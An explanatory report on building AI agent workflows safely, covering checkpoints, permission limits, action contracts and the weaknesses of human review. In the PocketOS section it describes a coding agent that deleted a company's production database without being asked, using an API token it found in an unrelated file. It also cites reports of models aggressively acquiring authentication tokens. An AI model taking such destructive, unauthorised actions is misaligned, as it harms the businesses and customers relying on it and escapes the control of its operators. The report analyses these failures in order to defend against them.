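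Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends trying the whole task with a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and splitting it up only if that proves unreliable. This is sensible for the analysis, and the single agent gives the company a baseline for judging whether extra calls help. The approach doesn't work for the sign-off and submission, because a prompt can't guarantee that the nurse approves first or that a case isn't lost during a three-day wait.

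### Where to put checkpoints

The clearest place for a checkpoint is just before a step that nobody can fully reverse. Microsoft's guide recommends scheduling such steps only after all critical checks have succeeded. AWS's guide to human oversight divides actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying staff, and those that need approval. In the MRI workflow, reading records would fall in the first group, asking a clinic for a report in the second, and submitting the request in the third.

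Another good place for a check is after a step that later steps depend on. A wrong coverage lookup, for example, makes the rest of the work useless. Code can check the lookup without a nurse by comparing the plan number, the patient's name and the dates with the insurer's current data, which takes a second or so.

A third kind of checkpoint applies only to some cases, depending on the evidence. The workflow stops for a person if a finding is conflicting or a missing document hasn't arrived in time.

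Having a person check everything would take a lot of time. At 200 requests a day and five minutes per review, one sign-off per request takes nurses about 17 hours a day. Adding a review after the coverage lookup and another after the necessity review would raise that to 50 hours. If the workflow adds one extra review only for the 15% of requests with incomplete or conflicting evidence, the total is about 19 hours. Skipping the other reviews makes sense only if the automatic tests catch most of the errors the nurse would have caught.

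AWS also describes standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a type of action once and later actions of that type go through without review. This suits routine requests for clinic reports but is a poor fit for submissions, because two submissions can have the same format but very different medical evidence.

### How workflows go wrong

An early error can pass through every later stage. Suppose the patient changed insurers in January, but the hospital's record still lists the old plan and the old insurer hasn't closed it. The lookup finds an active plan and retrieves the wrong criteria. The necessity review then finds good evidence for each criterion, and the nurse receives a well-sourced request to the wrong insurer. The workflow needs a second source, such as the insurance card from the patient's latest visit, because more checks against the same record won't help. After a correction,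 the orchestrator must also discard all the work that relied on the wrong plan, so it has to track which inputs each output came from.

Endless retries are easy to create by accident. Temporal's software retries a failed step without limit unless the developer sets one. Limits at different levels also multiply. If the network library, the stage and the whole workflow each allow three attempts, one failing call can run 27 times. Model-led loops can also repeat for too long. Anthropic warns that an evaluator may keep finding minor faults long after quality has stopped improving, and Perera and colleagues saw planning-based agents get stuck in costly rounds of replanning after unfamiliar errors. Besides limits on each step, each case should have an overall limit on time and model calls, and a person should take over when the case reaches it.

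An approval can become outdated while a case waits. The nurse might approve the MRI on Tuesday, the doctor might decide on Wednesday that the patient needs a different scan, and an outage might delay submission until Thursday. Matching the request ID, as Temporal's sample does, stops an old answer from approving a new request, but it doesn't detect changes to the facts behind the same request. The orchestrator should therefore store a digital fingerprint of the approved text and its sources, and compare it with the current versions just before submission. It should also mark the approval as used. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restart can restore authority the agent has already used, which could let one approval cover two requests.

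Some cases fit no branch. A newborn may not be on a parent's plan yet, so the coverage lookup finds nothing. If the form allows only "active" and "inactive", the model has to pick one, and "inactive" might end the request. Every form and router needs a "none of these" option that sends the case to a person. Staff should also record why each case fit no branch, because a repeated reason, such as 20 newborns in a month, would justify adding a new one.

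### Letting an agent plan one stage

Adding branches works when the exceptions are few and recur, but it works badly for searching medical records. One patient has a single relevant note, while another has 20 years of records in four systems, including some from a physiotherapy clinic that changed its name. No fixed list of searches suits both. An agent could notice the clinic's new name in a letter and search for that next.

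Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down the path in advance, as in this search. The real C01 already uses an agent inside each stage. The necessity review suits an agent because it only reads data, and the nurse can check each finding against its passage. The agent would receive the same criteria and return the same form as before, so the rest of the workflow wouldn't have to change.

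The agent still needs a step limit. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study usually set theirs by rule of thumb, and the limit for this review might be 30 steps. If the agent reaches the limit, it should return "not found" and list the places it searched, so that the nurse doesn't repeat the work. If three standard searches find everything in 90% of cases, it is cheaper to run them first and start the agent only when something is missing.

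If the agent could also contact clinics or edit the patient's record, those actions would need the same keys, undo instructions and approvals as the rest of the workflow. It is usually simpler for the agent to return "ask this clinic for its report" as a finding and for the orchestrator to send the request in a separate stage.

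## Limiting what the agent can do

An agent that only searches medical records can choose its own searches without endangering the records, because its database account can't change them. An instruction such as "never edit a patient's record" does not guarantee that the records stay unchanged.

### Limits outside the model

Most limits that software enforces follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access that its task needs. Six of them cover most business deployments:

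| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | A database account that can't write | The agent repeats something confidential elsewhere |
| Sandbox (a sealed environment) | A copy of the software with test data and no connection to live systems | Someone leaves a live password in a file |
| Narrow tools | "Change a client's phone number" in place of "run any database command" | The agent picks the wrong client |
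| Permissions no wider than the user's | An agent working for a clerk can't read payroll if the clerk can't | The clerk's own permissions allow a harmful mistake |
| Spending and rate caps | $50 per refund, $200 per customer per month | Many small errors stay below the cap |
| Validation before any effect | The software rejects an invoice with no due date | The invoice is complete but wrong |

The system that carries out an agent's actions has to enforce the limits on them. A tool called "search orders" isn't read-only if it accepts any database command and runs it from an account that can delete orders.

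Caps need to limit the total as well as each action, because a $50 cap on each refund doesn't stop an agent from sending four $50 refunds for the same order. Rate caps are useful because agents can do damage quickly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If its only way to delete files had been a tool that paused for approval after 100, the other 47,900 would have survived.

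Limiting an agent's permissions addresses what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, where a program with broad authority misuses it on behalf of someone with less. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes giving an agent only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain that delegated the task. If a clerk may read invoices and issue refunds, and the agent's account may read invoices and payroll, the agent may only read invoices while it works for that clerk.

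Tallam also notes that ordinary permission systems check each request separately, so they miss harmful combinations. An agent may need to read a confidential contract and to email a supplier, but it shouldn't email the contract to the supplier. To prevent this, the software has to record what the agent has read and block messages to outsiders for the rest of the session.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies in the US and allied countries published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). According to the summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), they recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The first recommendation is sound, but the second, taken literally, would rule out the insurance-approval workflow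 because it handles medical records, even though a nurse checks every request.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's flagship model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

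1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details didn't match.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
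4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups stored with it seemed to be gone too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

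A different limit could have stopped each stage:

| Stage | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete storage | A rule in the software that a credential error ends the run and goes to a person |
| It finds the token | A sandbox containing only the files for the task, with passwords and tokens kept elsewhere |
| It uses the token for something else | A token that can only change domains |
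| It sends its own request to Railway | No general command line, or a network block on Railway's API |
| The volume disappears at once | A delay before deletion, or approval through a channel the agent can't use |
| The backups seem to disappear too | Backups in a separate account that the token can't reach |

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted its written rules, which included a blunt order never to guess and a ban on destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, so the ban didn't literally cover a deletion request to Railway. A sensible person would have seen that the ban was meant to cover such requests too, but the model either failed to infer this or went ahead anyway.

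Software limits can also have gaps because someone forgot something, and this is much more serious in a list of banned actions than in a list of permitted ones. If nobody remembers to ban storage deletion, the agent can delete storage. Leaving a harmless action off a list of permitted actions is only annoying, because the agent gets an error and a person has to add the action.

### Checking the founder's account

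Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts, that the agent found a token with access to the whole account and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway's staff already knew about this difference. After a customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API on April 13, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer described the mistake as their own, so the API was dangerous for people too.

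Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments and resources but mostly right about operations, because none of those tokens is described as limited to one kind of action. Railway's separate login system for outside apps does offer finer permissions. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token restricted to that environment could probably still have deleted the production volume.

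Railway recovered the data, so the worst part of Crane's account was wrong, though he couldn't have known that when he wrote it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on April 27. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. A company shouldn't rely on copies that it can't see or restore itself, especially when more than 30 hours can pass before the host knows whether they will work.

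The agent's reasons are much less certain. It wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in both environments, which makes this plausible. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate such statements from their training and the current conversation, and may write what the user seems to want. The token and the deletion request are better evidence of what happened than the agent's apology.

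It is also unclear why Cursor's protections didn't work. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. In its report on the recovery, Tom's Hardware said it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Anthropic had already reported similar behaviour. In its system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, it noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic report as describing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. Anyone deploying the model therefore had reason to keep tokens out of its reach.

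Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours as well. According to a Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the volume is frozen during that time and the workspace's administrators get an email with a link to restore it. The delay makes the same accident far less damaging, but customers would still lose service until someone used the link. It also wouldn't stop an agent with the database password from emptying the tables without deleting the volume.

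Newer models still cause these accidents. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, published in July, Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. News stories can't establish how often this happens, because nobody reports the runs that go well, but they are reason enough for companies to keep these limits after upgrading the model.

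### How a typed action contract works

At PocketOS, the model wrote its own request to Railway. A safer design gives the model a list of actions and lets ordinary software carry them out. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built a system like this for a business application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. Each action has a typed action contract, a machine-checked definition of its inputs, required permission, validation rules and effects. A contract for updating a client looks roughly like this:

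| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A client's ID or a search term, plus the details to change |
| Permission | The user may update clients |
| Validation | The same rules as the application's own form |
| Effect | The application's own update function runs |
| Result | A short confirmation, or an error that names the problem |

Suppose a user types "Update John's phone number" and gives the new number. The company has three clients called John and requires confirmation for changes to contact details.

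The first limit is permission filtering, in which the application checks the user's permission for every action and sends the model only the actions that pass. In one test, a user with a restricted role could use only three of the six actions. Creating a client was not one of them, so the model did not receive that action and replied that it didn't have that capability. If a permission check crashes, the software leaves the action out.

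The model then picks "update client" from the list and fills in "John" and the new number. Before changing anything, the software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields, and applies the same validation rules it would apply to a person filling in the form. If a field is missing, the software returns an error that names it, so the model can ask for it.

The next step is disambiguation. The software searches for John, finds John Smith, John Doe and John Williams, and returns all three with details that tell them apart. It changes nothing until the user picks one.

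The user picks John Smith, and the change goes into a list of pending actions. The user can confirm the change, remove it or cancel the whole request. A company can let simple actions, such as creating a reminder, run immediately without confirmation.

Finally, the application makes the change with the same function that runs when a person clicks "Save". It takes the workspace (the part of the system that belongs to one team) from the page the user has open, so the model can't switch to another. The server then checks that the user belongs to that workspace.

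### What happened without the limits

Sohail and Haider tested the system on 25 scenarios in a staging copy of the application. They ran each scenario once with all the limits and once without permission filtering, validation (including disambiguation) and confirmation. The application's own server still checked permissions and workspaces in both setups. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

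With all the limits, the system completed 23 scenarios and made no unsafe changes. Without them, it completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice. The counts for each type of scenario below follow from the percentages in the paper, and a correct refusal counts as a completion:

| Scenario | All limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Action the user may not take | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Missing information | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
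| Ambiguous name | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Several actions in one request | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Record in another workspace | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Routine task | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Action not yet published to the model | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Sohail and Haider mainly attribute the higher completion rate to the useful feedback the limits gave the model. When a user asked for a new client called Acme, the full system reported that the email address and phone number were missing, and the model asked for them. Without validation, the model received only a general failure message. It guessed values twice and got the request through on the third attempt.

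Both versions of the Acme request count as completed, so this kind of feedback saved time but explains little of the six-scenario gap. If the third attempt also used guessed values, the new record contains invented contact details, and the trial shouldn't count as a success. Feedback better explains the results for ambiguous names, where the model could see from the list of matching clients that it needed to ask.

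Requests with several actions, such as creating a client and then an invoice for that client, account for two of the six. Without confirmation, the model sent the actions in quick succession and every such request failed. Sohail and Haider say the pause for approval made the pacing more reliable. A simpler possibility is that an invoice needs the new client's ID, which doesn't exist until the client has been created. If so, an orchestrator that waits for each action to finish would fix the problem without involving a person.

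The limits had modest drawbacks. Each routine action took about 6 seconds instead of 4.5, and 8 of the 25 scenarios needed a person to act after the initial request. Sohail and Haider also report that the full system was 13.5 times as fast as manual work, but this is only a rough estimate because they took the manual times from industry benchmarks instead of timing people on the tasks.

The results from 25 scenarios suggest that the difference in completion is real for this system, since six scenarios went better with the limits and none went worse. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, all six would have gone better with the limits only about 1.6% of the time. The absence of unsafe changes is weaker evidence of safety, because a system that made an unsafe change in 10% of such scenarios would still make none in 25 scenarios about 7% of the time.

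Sohail and Haider reply that repetition is pointless for limits that code enforces, just as nobody needs to check a program for the same error 100 times. This is reasonable for permission filtering if the code is right. Their early version calculated permissions only at the start of a session, so it missed later changes to a user's role. The argument doesn't apply to disambiguation, which depends partly on what the model writes.

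Sohail and Haider built the system, designed the scenarios and reported the results themselves, so they had an interest in a good outcome. A bigger problem is that the version without limits was their own system with parts switched off, which nobody had designed to work that way. A competent developer who built an agent without a confirmation step would presumably make it create the client before the invoice. They also didn't remove the limits one at a time, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The gap between the two versions would likely be smaller with a current model, which would probably ask "which John?" more often.

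### When every check passes and the record is wrong

The two unsafe changes are the most useful result, because ordinary security checks couldn't have caught them. In one, the model added a note to the wrong client, and in the other, it changed the wrong client's details and reported success.

Suppose a user asks the agent to change John's phone number, meaning John Smith, and the model picks John Doe. The user has permission to edit clients, the new number has the right format, and John Doe belongs to the right workspace. Every check passes because none of them tests which John the user meant. This is less of a problem on the application's normal screen, where the user opens a client's page before editing it. In a chat interface, the model chooses the client unless a disambiguation step asks the user to choose.

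Any application that made the user pick the record from a list would catch this kind of error, so Sohail and Haider overstate their case when they say that only their disambiguation and confirmation steps can. Disambiguation can also miss errors, because it starts only when a search finds more than one match. If a colleague saved John Smith as "Jonathan" and the search looks for the exact first name, it finds only John Doe and the change goes ahead. The contract also accepts a client's ID, which the model might copy from an earlier part of the conversation about someone else. In the test, the full system asked for clarification in three of the four ambiguous cases.

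A confirmation message should show enough detail to reveal a mistake. A user who reads "John Doe, Acme Ltd: replace 555-0117 with 555-0142?" has a better chance of noticing an error than one who reads "Update John's phone number?" The application should also keep the old number so that staff can restore it.

The PocketOS deletion was probably the same kind of error on a much larger scale. The token had permission, the request was valid and the volume existed, but it was the wrong one if the agent's explanation is right. Asking the agent to confirm wouldn't have helped, because it could have supplied whatever answer the system required. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. A message saying that the volume held the production database would probably have been enough to prevent the deletion.

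Some toolmakers have begun to add such checks. Prisma, which makes database software, says that its command-line tool refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents. Madden (2026) blames these accidents on the tools rather than the agents in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog. Prisma has a commercial reason to say so, and the PocketOS agent did take a drastic step that nobody had requested. A check in a command-line tool also wouldn't have stopped that agent, which sent its request directly to Railway's API. The check needs to be on the server, where every request has to pass through it.

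## Making human review effective

A confirmation step protects a database only if the reviewer makes a good decision. Reviewers must be competent in the work and have enough time, access to the evidence, the authority to refuse, and a workable alternative when they refuse.

The nurse who signs off MRI requests knows what a physiotherapy report looks like, so she can tell when the model has mistaken a referral for one. A clerk without her training could only check that every field is filled in. If the hospital gives her all 200 of the day's requests in one eight-hour shift, she has less than two and a half minutes for each instead of five and will probably stop opening the sources.

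Reviewers should see the original passages as well as the agent's case for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that checks the agent's actions. The classifier caught fewer unauthorised actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Human reviewers may react differently, but it seems sensible to show them the original passages before the agent's case.

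The nurse's authority to refuse means little if she then has to write the request by hand while the queue grows. She needs a button that returns the case to the necessity review with a note. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites similar conditions from research on medical AI, where a clinician's presence is not enough without understanding, mental space, authority and a real opportunity to intervene.

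### Five forms of review

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One plainly dangerous action | Harm from several actions that each look harmless |
| Approving a plan | A wrong goal, a poor approach or a missing requirement | Departures from the plan and mistakes in carrying it out |
| Reviewing the result | Visible faults in the finished work | Side effects elsewhere, and damage already done |
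| Sampling finished cases | Common errors and changes in the error rate | Rare errors, and any error outside the sample |
| Monitoring, with the power to interrupt | Loops, drift and slow damage | Fast actions, and errors that look like progress |

At PocketOS, requiring approval for each action could have prevented the deletion if someone had read the request. Approving a plan in advance probably wouldn't have, because the agent decided to delete storage only after it ran into the credential problem. Someone monitoring the agent would have had nine seconds to react, and someone reviewing the result would have found the database already gone.

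Checking a random sample of finished cases is a good way to estimate how often ordinary errors occur, but a company can't rely on it to catch rare, serious ones. If 2 of 1,000 cases contain a serious error and a reviewer checks a random 5%, the chance of seeing at least one of the two is about 10%.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's post on building auto mode, from around March 2026, says that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its August announcement puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't state what period either figure covers or how it counted approvals, so the increase is weak evidence that people became less careful. Better models would also lead to more approvals.

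A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users reject 3% of the safe ones because they would prefer another approach. A careful user who catches 90% of the dangerous commands would approve 96.9% of all requests, and a careless user who catches 10% would approve 97.0%, so their approval rates wouldn't show which one was careful.

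Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts. But a plan also contains more choices to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision.

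Testing whether people catch dangerous commands requires planting some. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replace the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

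Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, though part of the drop may reflect who was still being tested, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin provide some support for the fatigue explanation, citing studies in which clinicians responded less to alerts as the alerts repeated. The clinicians ignored warnings while the testers clicked "approve", but both groups seem to have fallen back on the easiest response.

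The 13.6% catch rate probably understates what a developer working on a live system would catch. The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Its earlier post reported a worse result for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic conceded there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Even so, a catch rate near 14% is far too low for a company to treat a permission prompt as its main protection.

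### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied what experienced users do by interviewing 17 developers who used agents for work at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each, and covered what developers did before, during and after a run. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes.

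The researchers found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions in advance, worked out a plan with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the output. They put a lot of effort into planning, often splitting a job into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and the researchers suspect this was because it finished small tasks quickly and the results were easy to check.

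Developers discussed reviewing the output more than any other form of oversight, and they found it hard. One said that understanding of the code was "very surface level" because someone else had written it. Agents also produce a lot of code, and after each correction developers felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else. Stepping in during a run was also difficult. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

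To cope with this, the developers used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Check the plan and assume the agent followed it | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests leave out a requirement, or the agent wrote them with the same misunderstanding |
| Skim the output, the summary or the agent's reasons | The error is small, or the summary leaves it out |
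| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent is wrong and the reviewer can't tell |

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the check where the reviewer knows least. One developer who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier shipped a feature in it after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although different models can make the same mistakes.

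Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, which seems fair given how much code there is to read. Some could become sound practice. One participant proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and ignore the code, which could work where tests can capture everything that matters. But a developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked.

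The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, since nobody measured them. The developers also worked mostly at well-funded companies, gave their agents fairly small tasks and used mid-2025 agents. Longer tasks probably make monitoring more important and reading the whole output less realistic.

### When AI advice makes people worse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The best-known evidence for it comes from research in which a person makes one decision with advice from an AI system, a task similar to a reviewer's job but not the same.

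Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores:

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
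|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that points to a likely reason. In spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with its advice 69%. On bird pictures, the AI system was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with its advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who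 are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the advice.

The trial of 457 clinicians tested the effect of systematically wrong AI advice. The Hospitalist reported that hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states looked at nine written cases of patients with acute breathing problems and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and a biased model lowered it by 11.3.

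The explanations didn't prevent this loss, even though they exposed the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an "explain this decision" button makes human review safer.

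Agreement with a wrong answer isn't always automation bias, though, since people also make the same mistakes on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors handled 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant and some without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, but doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The 17-point gap could be chance, and one of the three researchers works for the assistant's maker. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the right diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without.

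### What applies to reviewing an agent

These experiments give good reason to expect that wrong output will sometimes mislead competent reviewers, but the effect may not be the same size in other settings. The clinicians judged written cases and could not examine the patient, while a nurse who doubts a finding can phone the clinic. The biased models were also designed to make systematic errors, so the 11.3 points come from a bad model rather than a typical one.

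The meta-analysis needs even more careful interpretation. Its experiments mostly predate today's agents, and in most of them the person and the AI system each made the whole decision. A reviewer at work may know something the agent doesn't. The comparison with "the better of the two" also relies on hindsight, since a company often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI system will do better. A reviewer whose job is to stop one catastrophic payment a year could be worth the cost even without improving average accuracy.

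Evidence from clinics is similarly mixed. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, experts found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final records, so clinicians kept out fewer than half. In 118 encounters, however, the system fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure rates.

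### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking for fewer approvals is the most obvious remedy. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files without asking, and it also edits files inside the project without asking because a developer can inspect and reverse those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. A person takes over only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so they see a few doubtful cases instead of hundreds of routine ones.

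The decline over long sessions suggests that fewer requests should help, but Anthropic's testers, even when fresh, caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so the requests also have to be better. Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a danger, it had usually identified the risk but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer can make the same mistake, so a request should name the exact target, as with the three Johns, and state whether the action is reversible.

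Planted errors let a company measure its reviewers' attention. The software occasionally inserts a request with a known fault, records the reviewer's decision and prevents any approval from taking effect. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show whether review is working. The faults should resemble real ones, since a reviewer who catches an absurd payment may still miss a plausible one. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether planted errors also make people more attentive. It seems fair to tell reviewers that the company uses them.

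Warning people that an AI system can be wrong helps a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which volunteers classified tissue samples for an invented disease, with advice from a biased AI system. Volunteers followed the system's errors less when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. In the third experiment, however, people who received both a warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy, because the colour of most of the cells gave the answer. The first experiment used students, so professionals might do better, but a banner saying "AI can make mistakes" is not enough.

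Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) used this order with 50 physicians, who watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about the case and then reconsidered their answers after advice from GPT-4. Everyone answered first, so the design can't show whether that order is better than seeing the advice immediately. Recording judgements first is still useful on a sample of cases, because it shows how often the advice changes a right answer to a wrong one. Doing it on every case would use up most of the time the agent saves.

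A second reviewer often adds little, because reviewers tend to miss the same things and the second may relax after seeing that the first approved. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% only if their catches were independent. In Anthropic's figures, the classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer is probably most useful with different information or a different task, such as checking the supplier's bank details while the first reviewer checks the invoice.

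Routing by risk sends people the cases where an error would be expensive or where they are likely to know more than the agent. The meta-analysis indirectly supports the second criterion, since combinations of people and AI did best where people were better than the AI. Direct evidence is limited because only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be chance. A random sample of the remaining cases still needs review, as in the insurance-approval system.

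### When the reviewer takes the blame

Human oversight can protect the company more than the customer. If an agent prepares 200 requests a day and a nurse approves each one, her name is on every error, even though the hospital chose the agent and set her workload. The hospital can then blame her for a failure in how it designed the process.

Legal practice may reinforce this. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. People who work in AI governance told IAPP that oversight isn't meant to solve every risk. It depends on someone with enough training and authority to notice that something is wrong.

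This is a serious objection to nominal review, but not to all review. A company should record what the reviewer saw, how many cases the reviewer had that day, and whether refusing was a realistic option, because these records can show where responsibility lies. Results from planted errors are useful too. If they show that trained staff catch only 14% of a certain kind of error under normal conditions, a reviewer who misses one has done what most colleagues would have done, and the company needs to change the process.

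### What EU law requires, and when

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

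For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some policing and border uses are exempt.

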